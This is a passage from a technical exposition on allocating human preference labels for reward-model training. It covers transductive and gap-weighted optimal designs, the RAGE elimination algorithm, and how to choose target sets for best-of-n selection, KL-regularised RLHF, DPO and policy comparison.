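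The running example shows why. If the targets are A against B and A against C, the rule never again selects B against C once that pair has any labels. The design approaches an even split between b₁ and b₂, which has a variance of 2 instead of 1.87. A label on B against C is valuable because it helps with both targets, but the rule accounts for only one target at a time.

Degenne and colleagues propose a variant that counts how often each target pair has had the largest variance. It uses the counts as weights and moves labels to the pair b with the largest weighted sum of (bᵀM⁻¹t)², which is the sum in the optimality condition. The variant worked on every instance they tested, but they have no proof that it always converges. A developer can check a particular result by putting the final weights into the lower bound above.

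Converting the shares into whole numbers of labels is no harder than before, because the rounding rules of Fiez and colleagues apply to any target set.

### Targets that no label can inform

All of these results assume that the target pairs lie in the span of Q. If a target t does not, there is a vector u with u·b = 0 for every pair b in Q and u·t ≠ 0. Adding a multiple of u to θ leaves the probability of every label unchanged but can change the reward difference θ·t to any value, so no number of labels can identify this difference. In this case, γ = 0 and ρ(T) is infinite.

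Fiez and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the query vectors span all d dimensions. This assumption often fails for reward models, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt carry no information about features that depend only on the prompt. Han and colleagues note that labels from such comparisons determine rewards only up to a term that depends on the prompt, so they restrict their analysis to the span of the comparison vectors.

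The missing term matters when a developer wants to compare rewards across prompts, for instance to find the questions that a language model answers worst or to apply one quality threshold to all prompts. Suppose the running example has a third feature, which is 0 for the prompt with responses A, B and C and 1 for a second prompt. The difference in this feature is zero for any two responses to the same prompt, but nonzero between A and a response to the second prompt. Labels within prompts therefore cannot determine the difference in reward between those two responses. The developer would need comparisons across prompts or scores on a common scale.

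A hidden-state feature that mostly reflects the prompt may still vary slightly between responses. The target is then identifiable, but estimating it precisely takes very many labels. For example, if the feature differs by at most 0.01 between responses to the same prompt and by 1 between two prompts, γ is at most 0.01, and the prediction variance for a comparison across those two prompts is at least 10,000.

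Regularisation can hide a target direction that no label informs. Yu and colleagues add a multiple of the identity to the information matrix, which makes it invertible and every computed variance finite. For such a direction, the finite value comes entirely from the penalty on large weights. Before adding the penalty, a developer should therefore check that the target vectors lie in the span of the query vectors, by testing whether appending them to the matrix of query vectors raises its rank.

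## Adaptive designs that narrow the target set

A transductive design fixes the target set before any labels arrive. When labels come in batches, the developer can remove target pairs between batches, because some comparisons take only a few labels to settle and others take many. This helps when the reward model only has to support a decision, such as which response to a prompt is best, which response in each pair people prefer, or which k items are best. *Optimal Top-$k$ Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) studies the last case, with the goal of using as few comparisons as possible on average.

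### Precision in proportion to the gap

Suppose again that annotators report reward differences, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. After n labels, the confidence interval for the gap of a target pair t is

θ̂·t ± c √(tᵀM(λ)⁻¹t / n),

where c depends on the confidence level and grows very slowly with the number of targets. The labels have settled the sign of the gap once this interval excludes zero, which happens when its half-width is smaller than |θ̂·t|. Replacing the estimated gap with the true one gives

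n > c² · tᵀM(λ)⁻¹t / (θ·t)².

The pair with the largest ratio of prediction variance to squared gap therefore determines how many labels the developer needs. The best design minimises this ratio, and the value it reaches is

ψ* = min over λ of max over t in T of tᵀM(λ)⁻¹t / (θ·t)².

Soare and colleagues derived this gap-weighted criterion for finding the best item. Degenne and colleagues note that it is a transductive criterion in which every target is divided by its own gap, so the optimality condition for transductive designs applies to it too. The target set T contains the differences between the best response and each of its rivals if the goal is to find the best response, or every pair if the goal is to find the sign of every preference.

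In the running example, let the rewards of A, B and C be 0, 1 and 0.8. The hardest comparison is B against C, with a gap of 0.2.

| Goal of the design | Share of B against C | Share of each comparison with A | Largest variance ÷ gap² | Variance, B against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50 | 2 |
| Best response | 0.96 | 0.02 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Sign of every pair | 0.94 | 0.03 | 26.2 | 16.8 |

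An estimate has the wrong sign only if its error exceeds the gap. With a union bound over B's two rivals, 190 labels are enough to identify B as the best response with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 369 under equal labelling.

No method can do much better. Fiez and colleagues prove that any method that finds the best item with probability 1 − δ, whatever θ is, needs at least ψ* log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average. The labels must distinguish the true θ from every alternative in which a rival overtakes the best item, and the hardest alternative to rule out corresponds to the largest ratio. Their proof omits a factor of ½ in the distance between two normal distributions. Including it doubles the bound, which then matches the one in Degenne and colleagues. In the example, the doubled bound is 109 labels.

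The optimal design depends on θ, however, so a developer cannot compute it in advance.

### RAGE, round by round

RAGE (Randomized Adaptive Gap Elimination), the algorithm of Fiez and colleagues, approaches the optimal design without knowing θ. It starts with K candidates, for instance the responses to one prompt, and eliminates them in rounds. Round t has five steps:

1. Put the feature difference of every two surviving candidates into the target set Tₜ.
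2. Compute the transductive design for Tₜ on the full query set. Its value is ρ(Tₜ).
3. Collect 8 · 4ᵗ⁺¹ · (1 + ε) · ρ(Tₜ) · log(K²t²/δ) labels according to this design, where ε allows for rounding.
4. Fit θ by least squares to the labels from this round alone.
5. Eliminate every candidate whose estimated reward is at least 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺²⁾ below that of another survivor.

The next round halves the tolerance, and the algorithm stops when one candidate remains. Eliminated candidates can still appear in labelled pairs, since only the target set shrinks.

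The number of labels in step 3 keeps the error on every target pair below 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺²⁾ with probability at least 1 − δ/t². The best candidate then stays in the set, because no other can appear to beat it by more than the error. A candidate that trails the best by 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ or more has an estimated deficit of at least 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺²⁾, so it is removed. The failure probabilities δ/t² add up to about 1.64δ, more than the δ that Fiez and colleagues state. Using δ/(2t²) instead keeps the total below δ and requires very few extra labels.

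In round t, only candidates within about 2⁻ᵗ of the best remain, so under the optimal gap-weighted design, the difference between any of them and the best has variance of at most ψ* · 4⁻ᵗ. The difference between two remaining candidates is the difference of two such vectors, so its variance is at most four times as large. The factor 4⁻ᵗ cancels the 4ᵗ in step 3, so each round uses at most 128(1 + ε)ψ* labels, times the logarithm. There are about log₂(1/Δ) rounds, where Δ is the smallest gap. RAGE therefore matches the lower bound up to logarithms and a constant, apart from the minimum number of labels that rounding requires in each round. Fiez and colleagues suspect that the factor log(1/Δ) is unnecessary.

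However, the constant is 128, compared with 2 in the lower bound. In the running example, with ε = 1/5 and δ = 0.05, the first round takes 1,596 labels, divided equally among the three pairs because all three are still targets. This is enough to eliminate A and, in about 98 per cent of runs, C, so the algorithm usually finishes before it adapts the allocation. The figures of 190 and 369 labels assume that the developer knows when to stop, whereas RAGE has to determine this. Even so, in a problem this small, its safety margins add more labels than adaptation could save.

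### How much a fixed design can lose

With many features, adaptive designs can save a much larger share of the measurements. Fiez and colleagues construct a problem with d/2 pairs of nearly tied items, in which any pair may contain the best item. Telling the two items in a pair apart takes on the order of 1/γ measurements, where γ is small when the items are nearly tied. A fixed design has to do this for every pair, so it needs on the order of d/γ measurements. An adaptive method can first find the pair that contains the best item and then concentrate on it, which takes on the order of d + 1/γ. When γ is small, the fixed design needs about d times as many measurements.

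In a second example, the items are the unit vectors e₁, …, e_d and a near-copy of e₁ at a small angle α, and θ = e₁. After the first round, only e₁ and its near-copy remain. Their difference is almost parallel to e₂, so measuring e₂ separates them best, even though e₂ is one of the worst items. Fiez and colleagues put the number of measurements at order d for RAGE and d/α² for a fixed design.

The figure for RAGE is too low because it is based on a gap of about α. The gap is actually 1 − cos α, or about α²/2, while the difference vector has length about α. If nearly all measurements go to e₂, the variance of the difference is about α². Dividing this by the squared gap, α⁴/4, gives 4/α². RAGE therefore needs on the order of d + 1/α² measurements. A design that spreads measurements over all d directions needs d/α², so adaptation still reduces the number of measurements by up to a factor of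 d when α is small.

In these examples, only one close tie matters and many gaps are large. Maiti, Xu and Jamieson (2026), in *On the Power of Adaptivity for $\varepsilon$-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, instead study how many measurements are needed to guarantee finding an item within ε of the best for the worst possible θ. For several natural sets of items, including the hypercube and the unit ball, they prove that adaptive methods improve on the best fixed design by at most logarithmic factors.

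They also construct a set where adaptation helps far more, made of k unit balls, each in its own d-dimensional subspace. Finding a good item in every ball takes on the order of kd²/ε² measurements. Estimating the value of a ball's best item, without finding the item, takes only d/ε². An adaptive method can therefore estimate this value for every ball and then search the most promising one, for a total of (kd + d²)/ε². Adaptation saves the most when, as here, a first round with relatively few measurements can rule out large parts of the problem. With k = d = 100, it reduces the total from 1,000,000/ε² to 20,000/ε².

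### Simulations

The example with the near-copy has become a standard benchmark. Soare and colleagues simulated it with an angle of 0.01, θ = 2e₁ and between 2 and 10 features, and averaged over 100 runs the number of measurements needed for 95 per cent confidence. Their phased algorithm, a forerunner of RAGE, needed hardly more measurements as the number of features grew, while the fixed designs needed more with every added feature because they kept measuring directions that no longer mattered.

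Fiez and colleagues repeated the benchmark and found that RAGE performed about as well as an allocation computed from the true θ. They also tested a transductive version in which the measurements were the unit vectors, and the candidates were half of those vectors plus a near-copy of each at an angle of 0.1. RAGE needed far fewer measurements than the fixed transductive design. In a third test, with items drawn at random from a sphere in five dimensions, RAGE clearly beat ALBA, an earlier elimination algorithm. Fiez and colleagues attribute this mainly to ALBA's use of a G-optimal design for the surviving items instead of a design for their differences.

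Degenne and colleagues computed the optimal allocation for the benchmark with two features and an angle of 0.1. It puts 95 per cent of the measurements on e₂ and nearly all the rest on e₁. The G-optimal design splits its measurements evenly between e₁ and e₂ and needs 1.8 times as many. The gain is modest because there are only two features.

In all these simulations, the rewards were exactly linear and the measurements were numerical scores. The benchmark also favours adaptive methods because it contains only one close tie. The stopping rules were very cautious. They allowed an error rate of 5 per cent, but no method returned a wrong answer in the simulations by Fiez and colleagues.

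### Why the labels come in rounds

In a benchmark by Soare and colleagues, choosing each pair to label based on all earlier labels did no better than the fixed designs, because its confidence intervals are wider. The interval for a given pair is a few standard errors wide when the allocation does not depend on the labels, but the standard guarantee is wider by a factor of about √d when it does. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the width, so the adaptive method needs about d times as many, which cancels the largest saving in the examples above.

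Adaptive designs that narrow the target set produce biased final estimates, even though each label is unbiased, because label noise affects which responses are measured next. If a few unlucky labels make a response look bad, the method stops collecting labels for it and the error is never corrected. If lucky labels make it look good, the method collects more labels and the error shrinks.

Better proofs cannot remove this penalty in general. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) gives a lower bound on the width of any confidence interval that is valid for adaptively collected data. *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023) notes that under arbitrary adaptive sampling, even the error in a single coefficient must grow with the number of features, d. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, extend the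 result to models with infinitely many features by replacing d with the maximal information gain γₙ, the largest log-determinant that n measurements can produce. They construct a sampling rule under which the estimate at one point, chosen before any data arrive, is off by about √γₙ standard errors, up to a constant factor, in more than half of all runs. A sensible rule may do much better, but a guarantee for every adaptive rule must cover these worst cases.

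Working in rounds avoids the penalty. RAGE fixes the design for a round before any labels from that round arrive, and it fits θ to those labels alone, so the narrower intervals are valid. However, it discards all earlier labels. The loss is small if ρ(Tₜ) stays about the same from round to round, because each round then has at least four times as many labels as the one before, so all earlier rounds together have at most a third as many as the last. If the first round eliminates most candidates, ρ(Tₜ) falls sharply, and the discarded labels may be most of the total.

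Hu and Simchi-Levi also mention data thinning, a recent alternative that separates the data used for choosing measurements from the data used for confidence intervals. The method they cite relies on normally distributed noise, so it does not apply when annotators only choose between two responses.

### The sign of every preference

Jun and colleagues adapted RAGE to logistic labels, such as choices between responses. In the number of labels their method needs, the term that grows with the required confidence has no factor of 1/κ, where κ is the smallest label weight. The unavoidable dependence on κ described earlier appears only in a separate term.

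Zhao and Jun argue that finding the best response is too weak a goal for a reward model. A model that picks the best of three responses has no regret, even if it ranks the other two the wrong way round. They require the correct sign of θ·b for every pair in the pool. The query set and the target set are then the same, and their criterion is

ρ* = min over λ of max over b in Q of bᵀH(λ)⁻¹b / (θ·b)²,

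the reward variance divided by the squared gap. G-optimal design looks only at the width of each confidence interval. This criterion also takes account of where the interval lies, since a wide interval far from zero needs no more labels, while a narrow one that contains zero does.

Like the plug-in designs described earlier, their algorithm begins with a G-optimal warm-up batch, which puts the estimated information matrix within a factor of 3 of its true value. Computing the size of this batch requires a lower bound on κ. The main rounds then resemble those of RAGE, with a tolerance that starts at 1 and halves each round. Each design is chosen to make the reward variance of the unsettled pairs small relative to the squared tolerance, and to keep the variance of all pairs low enough for the confidence bound of Jun and colleagues to apply. After each round, the algorithm removes every pair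 whose estimated gap exceeds the tolerance in absolute value, which eliminates all pairs with a true gap of more than twice the tolerance.

When no pairs are left, the algorithm sends every pair from the main rounds to the annotators again and fits the final model to the new labels alone. RAGE does not need this step because it returns only the name of the winner. Zhao and Jun want one θ̂ that gives the correct sign for every pair, and a model fitted to all the earlier labels would have no valid guarantee because the algorithm used those labels to choose the pairs. Relabeling doubles the number of labels the main rounds require. A developer who needs only the signs for the existing pool could skip this step and record each sign in the round that settles it.

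Zhao and Jun compare their result with a lower bound for logistic labels. If no gap exceeds B, any method that finds all the signs with probability 1 − δ, whatever θ is, needs on average at least

8κ_B ρ* log(1/(2.4δ))

labels, where κ_B is the label weight at a gap of B. The proof takes the pair with the largest ratio and shifts θ just far enough to reverse its sign. It then shows that the labels can barely distinguish the two parameters. The factor 8κ_B is 2 when all gaps are close to zero, as with numerical labels, and falls to 0.84 for B = 2 and 0.14 for B = 4. The term with ρ* in the upper bound is therefore close to optimal for moderate gaps, up to a constant and logarithms.

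However, the upper bound also has terms from the warm-up and from the variance limit on all pairs. These are usually larger than the term with ρ*, and they grow with d² regardless of the gap sizes. With 1,000 features and gaps of up to 2, the term with ρ* can exceed them only if the smallest gap is below 0.003. For 1.9 million pairs and 95 per cent confidence, the prescribed warm-up alone takes about 100 billion labels. In their experiments, Zhao and Jun use a practical version with only 5d warm-up labels, which the theorem does not cover.

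They also propose a simpler greedy method, which repeatedly labels the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the confidence interval) − |θ̂·b|.

This measures how far the interval extends past zero on its shorter side. The advantage shows in an example with d orthogonal pairs, where all the gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small ε. Choosing pairs by width alone spreads the labels almost evenly, so every pair gets the roughly 1/ε² labels that only the last one needs, for a total of order d/ε². The greedy method stops labelling a pair once its sign is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 200 compared with 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

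The greedy method uses the confidence bound for fixed designs, but each of its choices depends on earlier labels. In this example, a label on one pair gives no information about the others, so a union bound over the possible number of labels per pair would fix the proof. With correlated features, the √d penalty could return.

### What a developer gives up

Adaptive designs save labels when the gaps differ widely. If all gaps in the target set are equal, dividing by them only rescales the objective, so the best gap-weighted design is the ordinary transductive one.

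The gap-weighted criterion puts most labels on pairs with very small gaps, where a mistake loses the least reward. Zhao and Jun assume that no gap is exactly zero, since no number of labels could settle such a pair. But if the gaps of 1.9 million pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the smallest would be about one millionth. Reducing the standard error to that size would take about four trillion labels, even if they all went to that pair. A developer should therefore stop at a chosen tolerance and treat the remaining pairs as ties. Fiez and colleagues note that RAGE can easily stop early this way and return a nearly best item.

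The loss of uniform accuracy is harder to avoid. In the running example, the design for finding the best response nearly halves the variance for B against C, from 2 to 1.03, but raises the variance for B against A from 2 to 25.8. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the reward difference between B and A is 0.16 instead of 0.04. This larger error does not affect the choice of B, which is clearly better than A, but it matters if the developer later needs to know how much better B is or wants to compare a new response that resembles A.

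If each design has to wait for the previous labels, the six weekly deliveries in Lambert's example allow at most six rounds, and the budget will probably run out sooner. When only two of a prompt's 20 responses remain and annotators can compare them directly, RAGE requires about 5,300 labels in the second round, 23,000 in the third and 1.6 million in the sixth, even without the allowance for rounding.

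## Target sets derived from the use of the reward model

An error on a pair can do harm in one use of a reward model but not in another. The target set should therefore contain the comparisons that affect what the developer does with the model. For a fixed pool, a short derivation for each use identifies these comparisons.

### Picking the top-scored response

The simplest use of the reward model is to generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. As in the analysis of ODPO by Scheid and colleagues, the regret θ·b* is at most (θ − θ̂)·b*, where b* is the feature difference between the truly best response and the chosen one. A reward error of at most ε on every pair of responses to the same prompt therefore limits the regret to ε. Errors on other pairs are harmless, and an error on the pair that defines b* causes regret only if it underestimates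 the best response's lead.

In the pool with 10,000 prompts and 20 responses each, at most 10,000 of the 1.9 million pairs therefore affect the regret, one per prompt. The developer cannot target them in advance, because the chosen response depends on labels that have not been collected yet. The best response depends only on θ, so the relevant pairs are among the 190,000 that contain the best response to their prompt. Knowing which 190,000 pairs these are would help only moderately. For 20 responses with independent features, it would reduce the largest variance from 19 to 13.3, the value found earlier for comparisons with a known baseline. Without this knowledge, the target set is all pairs within prompts. If annotators can label all of these pairs, this is also the query set, and G-optimal design is suitable. Between batches of labels, the developer can narrow the target set as RAGE does.

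The bound holds for each prompt, so it covers both the regret on the worst prompt, which Scheid and colleagues study, and the average regret over prompts. The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of responses. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* shows that with a small label budget, choosing prompts poorly can keep the regret above a constant. It proposes labeling the prompts whose comparisons are most uncertain.

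### Training a policy with a KL penalty

In RLHF, the developer usually trains the language model to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − τ KL(π‖π₀),

where the expectation runs over prompts x and responses y from the policy π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π₀, usually the model before RLHF, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, explain that human feedback covers only a tiny fraction of possible interactions. Without a penalty, the policy might fill its answers with bold words or emoji to please the reward model. The best policy has a closed form:

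π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ).

If training finds the exact optimum, the learned policy π̂ has the same form with the predicted reward in place of r. Let Ĵ be the objective with predicted rewards. Since π̂ maximises Ĵ, the difference Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero, and subtracting it gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] − [J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)]
= E[(θ − θ̂)·(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′))]
≤ ε,

where y comes from π* and y′ from π̂, for the same prompt. The penalty terms cancel because they do not depend on the reward. A uniform error of ε therefore limits the loss to ε here too, but the relevant pairs are now all those that consist of one response from the optimal policy and one from the learned policy.

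This bound is often far too pessimistic, because the penalty makes the policy change smoothly with the reward. To find the exact loss for one prompt, let e(y) be the error in the predicted reward of response y. Let πₛ be the policy proportional to π* exp(s·e/τ), which moves from π* at s = 0 to π̂ at s = 1. The loss is τ KL(π̂‖π*), which equals

(1/τ) ∫₀¹ s Var(e) ds,

where the variance is over responses drawn from πₛ. If no two errors within the prompt differ by more than ε, this variance is at most ε²/4, so the loss is at most ε²/(8τ). Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed for a small loss ℓ grows in proportion to 1/(τℓ) instead of 1/ℓ², and that no method can improve on this rate in general. Halving a small loss thus takes twice as many labels, not four times as many.

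When the errors are small compared with τ, πₛ barely moves, and the loss is approximately

(1/(4τ)) E[((θ̂ − θ)·b)²],

where b is the feature difference of two independent responses from π* to the same prompt. The expected loss therefore depends on an average squared error over pairs, and a few large errors on unlikely responses hardly matter. Take again 1,000 features, 400,000 labels and reward gaps near zero, for which a G-optimal design gives every pair a standard error of at most 0.1 and the union bound puts all errors below 0.60. With τ = 0.5, the first bound on the loss is 0.60, the second is 0.09, and the approximate expected loss is at most 0.005.

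### Comparing the average value of policies

The average reward of a policy, without the penalty, is θ·φ(π), where φ(π) is the average feature vector of its responses over all prompts. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls φ(π) the feature expectation. The value difference between two policies π and π′ is θ·c, with

c = φ(π) − φ(π′).

The vector c is an average of feature differences within prompts. The target set for comparing two given policies is the single direction c, however many prompts there are.

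Estimating this difference takes few labels. Suppose the developer repeatedly draws a prompt, takes one response from each policy and has an annotator compare them. Then the design matrix is M = E[bbᵀ] and c = E[b]. Since M − ccᵀ is a covariance matrix, it has no negative eigenvalues, so cᵀM⁻¹c is at most 1 for any number of features.

The difference from uniform accuracy is greatest when prompts have nothing in common. Suppose there are N prompts with one pair of responses each, and the feature difference of pair i is the unit vector eᵢ. Equal labelling gives M = I/N, so every pair has prediction variance N, and by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem no design has a smaller maximum. Now compare two policies, and let wᵢ be the difference between their probabilities of giving the first response to prompt i. Then c = (1/N) Σ wᵢeᵢ, and its variance is

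N · Σ wᵢ²/N² = (1/N) Σ wᵢ² ≤ 1,

because each wᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The errors on different prompts are independent and average out. With 10,000 prompts, 100,000 labels and gaps near zero, the standard error is 0.63 for each pair but at most 0.0063 for the value difference between the policies.

This precision applies only to policies that the developer fixed independently of the labels. Training a policy on the reward model shifts it towards responses whose rewards are overestimated, so the errors no longer average out. Suppose every gap in the example is 0.5. With ten labels per pair and ties broken at random, the majority favours the worse response in about 22 per cent of pairs. A policy that always gives the response with the higher predicted reward then loses 0.11 per prompt on average, far more than the standard error of 0.0063, and almost certainly loses 0.5 on some prompt. A dataset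 large enough to evaluate two finished models may be much too small to train a new one.

### What the averaged regret depends on

Zhu and colleagues give a guarantee for training that also depends on a single averaged direction. They measure regret as an average over prompts, and their bound is proportional to

√((d + log(1/δ))/n) · √(cᵀM⁻¹c), with c = φ(π*) − v,

leaving out a small regularisation term. The second factor is their coverage term, which measures how well the labelled pairs inform the average feature vector of the best policy, relative to a fixed vector v.

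The vector v is necessary because annotators only compare responses. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1,1) and (1,0), so the labels give information only about the second feature. The coverage term then grows without limit as the regularisation goes to zero if v = 0, but is at most 1 if v = (1,0). They suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. Another option is the average feature vector of a reference policy over the same prompts, which makes c an average of feature differences within prompts.

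In the N-prompt example, this choice keeps the coverage term at 1 or below. The bound on the average regret is then of order √(d/n), compared with d/√n for the ellipsoid bound on each pair. With d = 10,000 features, the two rates differ by a factor of 100.

The bound applies to a pessimistic choice of policy, in which the developer computes the lowest value of θ·(φ(π) − v) over the confidence ellipsoid for θ for each policy and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. If the ellipsoid contains the true θ, the chosen policy's true value is at least its lowest value, which is at least the lowest value of π*. The regret therefore cannot exceed the gap between the true and lowest values of π*. Uncertainty about bad policies does not affect this bound, so the labels do not have to cover responses that only bad policies give.

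Without pessimism, the policy can choose a response whose estimated reward is high only because few labels inform it. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of labels n above one, while the regret of the pessimistic policy falls as 1/√n. They note that it may not be possible to implement the pessimistic algorithm directly for neural networks, but a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model has a similar effect.

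The developer still doesn't know π* when choosing the pairs. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a set of plausible candidates by drawing several reward functions from the current beliefs and finding a good policy for each. They then take the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain and ask the question that is most informative about that difference. If the beliefs are normally distributed, this question reduces the variance of the difference the most, so each step is a transductive design for a single target.

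For example, suppose a robot collects food and can ask how much a person likes each of four items. Two routes could plausibly be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot only has to ask about the apple and the corn, two questions instead of four. In simulated driving and robot control tasks, the method matched or exceeded earlier methods with significantly fewer questions.

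Considering every pair of policies would be more thorough, but *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that finding the pair with the most uncertain value difference is computationally intractable in reinforcement learning. Its method instead draws a random θ from around the confidence set, trains a policy on it, and compares a response from this policy with one from the previous policy.

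### Rankings and implicit rewards

Some uses depend on every comparison within a prompt. Zhao and Jun object that regret ignores the order of the responses below the best. This matters little if the developer always picks from the whole pool, but it matters more if the candidates vary. When a system draws 4 of a prompt's 20 responses at random and keeps the best of them, 80 per cent of the draws omit the overall best, and the order of the other responses then determines which one the system keeps.

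Training with a KL penalty also uses the lower-ranked responses, and it depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their signs. With τ = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. A reward model that predicts a gap of 3 when the true gap is 1 has the order right but still trains a distorted policy. Zhao and Jun's criterion requires only the correct sign for every pair, so it suits ranking but is too weak for this kind of training. They leave open how a reward model's performance affects the final language model.

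In DPO, the trained policy itself defines an implicit reward, τ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Differences in this implicit reward replace predicted reward differences. In *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) seek to keep the largest error in these differences small over a dataset with two candidate responses per prompt. They call this the largest logit error, because the implicit reward difference is the log-odds that annotators prefer the first response. They choose this measure because it also limits other errors. For example, the error in any predicted preference probability is at most a quarter of the largest logit error.

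For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, the logit error on a pair is proportional to (θ̂ − θ)·b, so this is again the G-optimal setting with identical query and target sets. Kveton and colleagues label one prompt at a time, choosing the pair that most increases the determinant of the estimated information matrix. They prove that the largest logit error falls roughly as d/√n if the dataset is diverse enough. Their selection rule does not quite match the goal of reducing this error, because maximising the determinant can neglect pairs where one response is strongly preferred, while the largest logit error counts all pairs equally.

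The target set in their theorem also contains only one pair per prompt. A trained policy can give other responses, and their probabilities depend on implicit rewards that this maximum does not cover. If the developer extends the target set to all pairs in the pool, an error of at most ε keeps the odds between any two responses to a prompt within a factor of exp(ε/τ) of their correct value. This factor is 1.2 for ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, but 2.7 for τ = 0.1. Kim and colleagues argue for judging alignment by how close the learned policy is to π*, because a high average reward can hide problems such as a collapse in response variety.

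### Worst-case or average accuracy

Several of these uses depend on an average, which suggests the criterion

trace(M(λ)⁻¹W), with W = Σₜ pₜ ttᵀ,

where pₜ is the weight of target pair t and the weights sum to 1. This is the average prediction variance, and a design that minimises it is V-optimal. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) explains that W expresses how important accuracy is in each direction of the parameter space. The transductive criterion of Yu and colleagues has the same form, and A-optimality corresponds to setting W to the identity.

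A small average error limits the error on each pair, though often only loosely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared error on a pair b is at most bᵀW⁻¹b times the average squared error over the target pairs. In the N-prompt example with equal weights, this factor is N. Zhao and colleagues define the coverage of a reference policy by the corresponding ratio for single responses, and note that a G-optimal design can reduce this coverage to order d.

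The argument for minimising worst-case error is strongest for prompts that are rare but serious. Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts with one pair each. In 998 of the pairs, the feature difference is (1,0,0). One prompt is a dangerous request, and its pair, a harmful answer and a refusal, has feature difference (0,1,0). The last pair contains a garbled response that the language model would almost never give, and has feature difference (0,0,1). The V-optimal design gives the dangerous request 3 per cent of the labels. With 400 labels and a reward gap of 1 in favour of the refusal, the fitted reward model scores the harmful answer higher about 5 per cent of the time. The G-optimal design gives this pair a third of the labels, which makes this mistake extremely unlikely.

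A developer could also protect the dangerous request by giving it a larger weight in the average. Unlike the worst-case criterion, this requires estimating how harmful a mistake would be and how often such requests will come. Their frequency in the pool is a poor guide to their future frequency, because a person who discovers that a model answers a dangerous request can repeat it at will.

However, the G-optimal design also assigns a third of the labels to the garbled response. In general, the worst-case criterion gives every unusual direction in the pool equal importance, even if no useful policy would produce the response. With a KL penalty, a response that is a million times less likely than a typical one under the reference policy becomes as likely only if the reward model overestimates its reward by about 14τ relative to the typical response. Labels that reduce the error on such a response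 from 2τ to τ therefore have little effect on the trained policy. If the developer instead picks the top-scored response from the pool, a much smaller error can cause a garbled response to be selected, but deleting it from the pool takes less work than learning its reward.

### Targets between the two

One compromise is to divide the prompts into groups, such as topics or types of risk, and minimise the highest average variance among them. This limits the average variance of a rare group without limiting the variance of every outlier in it. In the example, the developer could make the dangerous request its own group and put the garbled response with the ordinary prompts.

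A weighted maximum, the largest value of wₜ tᵀM⁻¹t, gives smaller weights to pairs that matter less. Minimizing it is an ordinary transductive design problem with each target vector t replaced by √wₜ · t, so the same algorithms and optimality checks apply. The adaptive designs use the special case where wₜ is one over the squared gap.

| Criterion | Variance, ordinary pairs | Variance, dangerous request | Variance, garbled response |
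|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs | 1.06 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Largest variance | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest group average | 2.00 | 2.06 | 63 |
| Weighted maximum, weights 1, 1 and 0.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 41 |

Both compromises keep the reward estimate accurate for the dangerous request and use only about 2 per cent of the labels on the garbled response. The group criterion loses much of this advantage if the developer can choose only the number of labels per group and annotators see random pairs from each group. Each group then acts like one of the lists in the matrix version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, and the best possible value of the criterion is d, which is 3 in the example, compared with 2.06 when the developer can choose the pairs.

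A third option is to target pairs that are likely under the reference policy, π₀. The KL objective depends on pairs from π*, which the developer does not know, but if rewards within a prompt differ by at most B, no response is more than exp(B/τ) times as likely under π* as under π₀. Kim and colleagues show that such a limit also applies to the feature covariance. The average squared error over pairs from π* is therefore at most exp(B/τ) times the average over pairs from π₀. With B = 2, this factor is 7.4 for τ = 1 and about 485 million for τ = 0.1. The average over the reference policy is thus a reasonable target when the KL penalty is strong, but it gives no useful guarantee when the penalty is weak.

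A developer should approximate this average with responses sampled from the reference policy. They should not set a minimum probability for individual responses, because even a typical long response has a tiny probability.

The table lists a suitable target set and criterion for each use.

| Use of the reward model | Target set | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the top-scored response to every prompt | All pairs within prompts, later only pairs of responses that could still be best | Largest variance |
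| Train a policy with a strong KL penalty | Pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy | Average variance |
| Train a policy with a weak KL penalty | All pairs within prompts | Largest variance, with smaller weights for implausible responses |
| Compare two given policies | The difference between their average feature vectors | Variance of this one direction |
| Choose among several candidate policies | The differences between their average feature vectors | Largest variance |
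| Rank all responses to each prompt | All pairs within prompts | Largest ratio of variance to squared gap |
| Train with DPO | Implicit reward differences for all pairs within prompts | Largest variance |
| Protect rare types of prompt | Pairs within prompts, grouped by type | Largest group average |

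## Responses that appear only after policy training

The target sets considered so far contain responses that exist, or that the developer can sample, before training. Training changes which responses the language model gives, and some may differ from everything in the pool. The target set then includes new pairs, but the error guarantee from the existing labels covers only the old ones.

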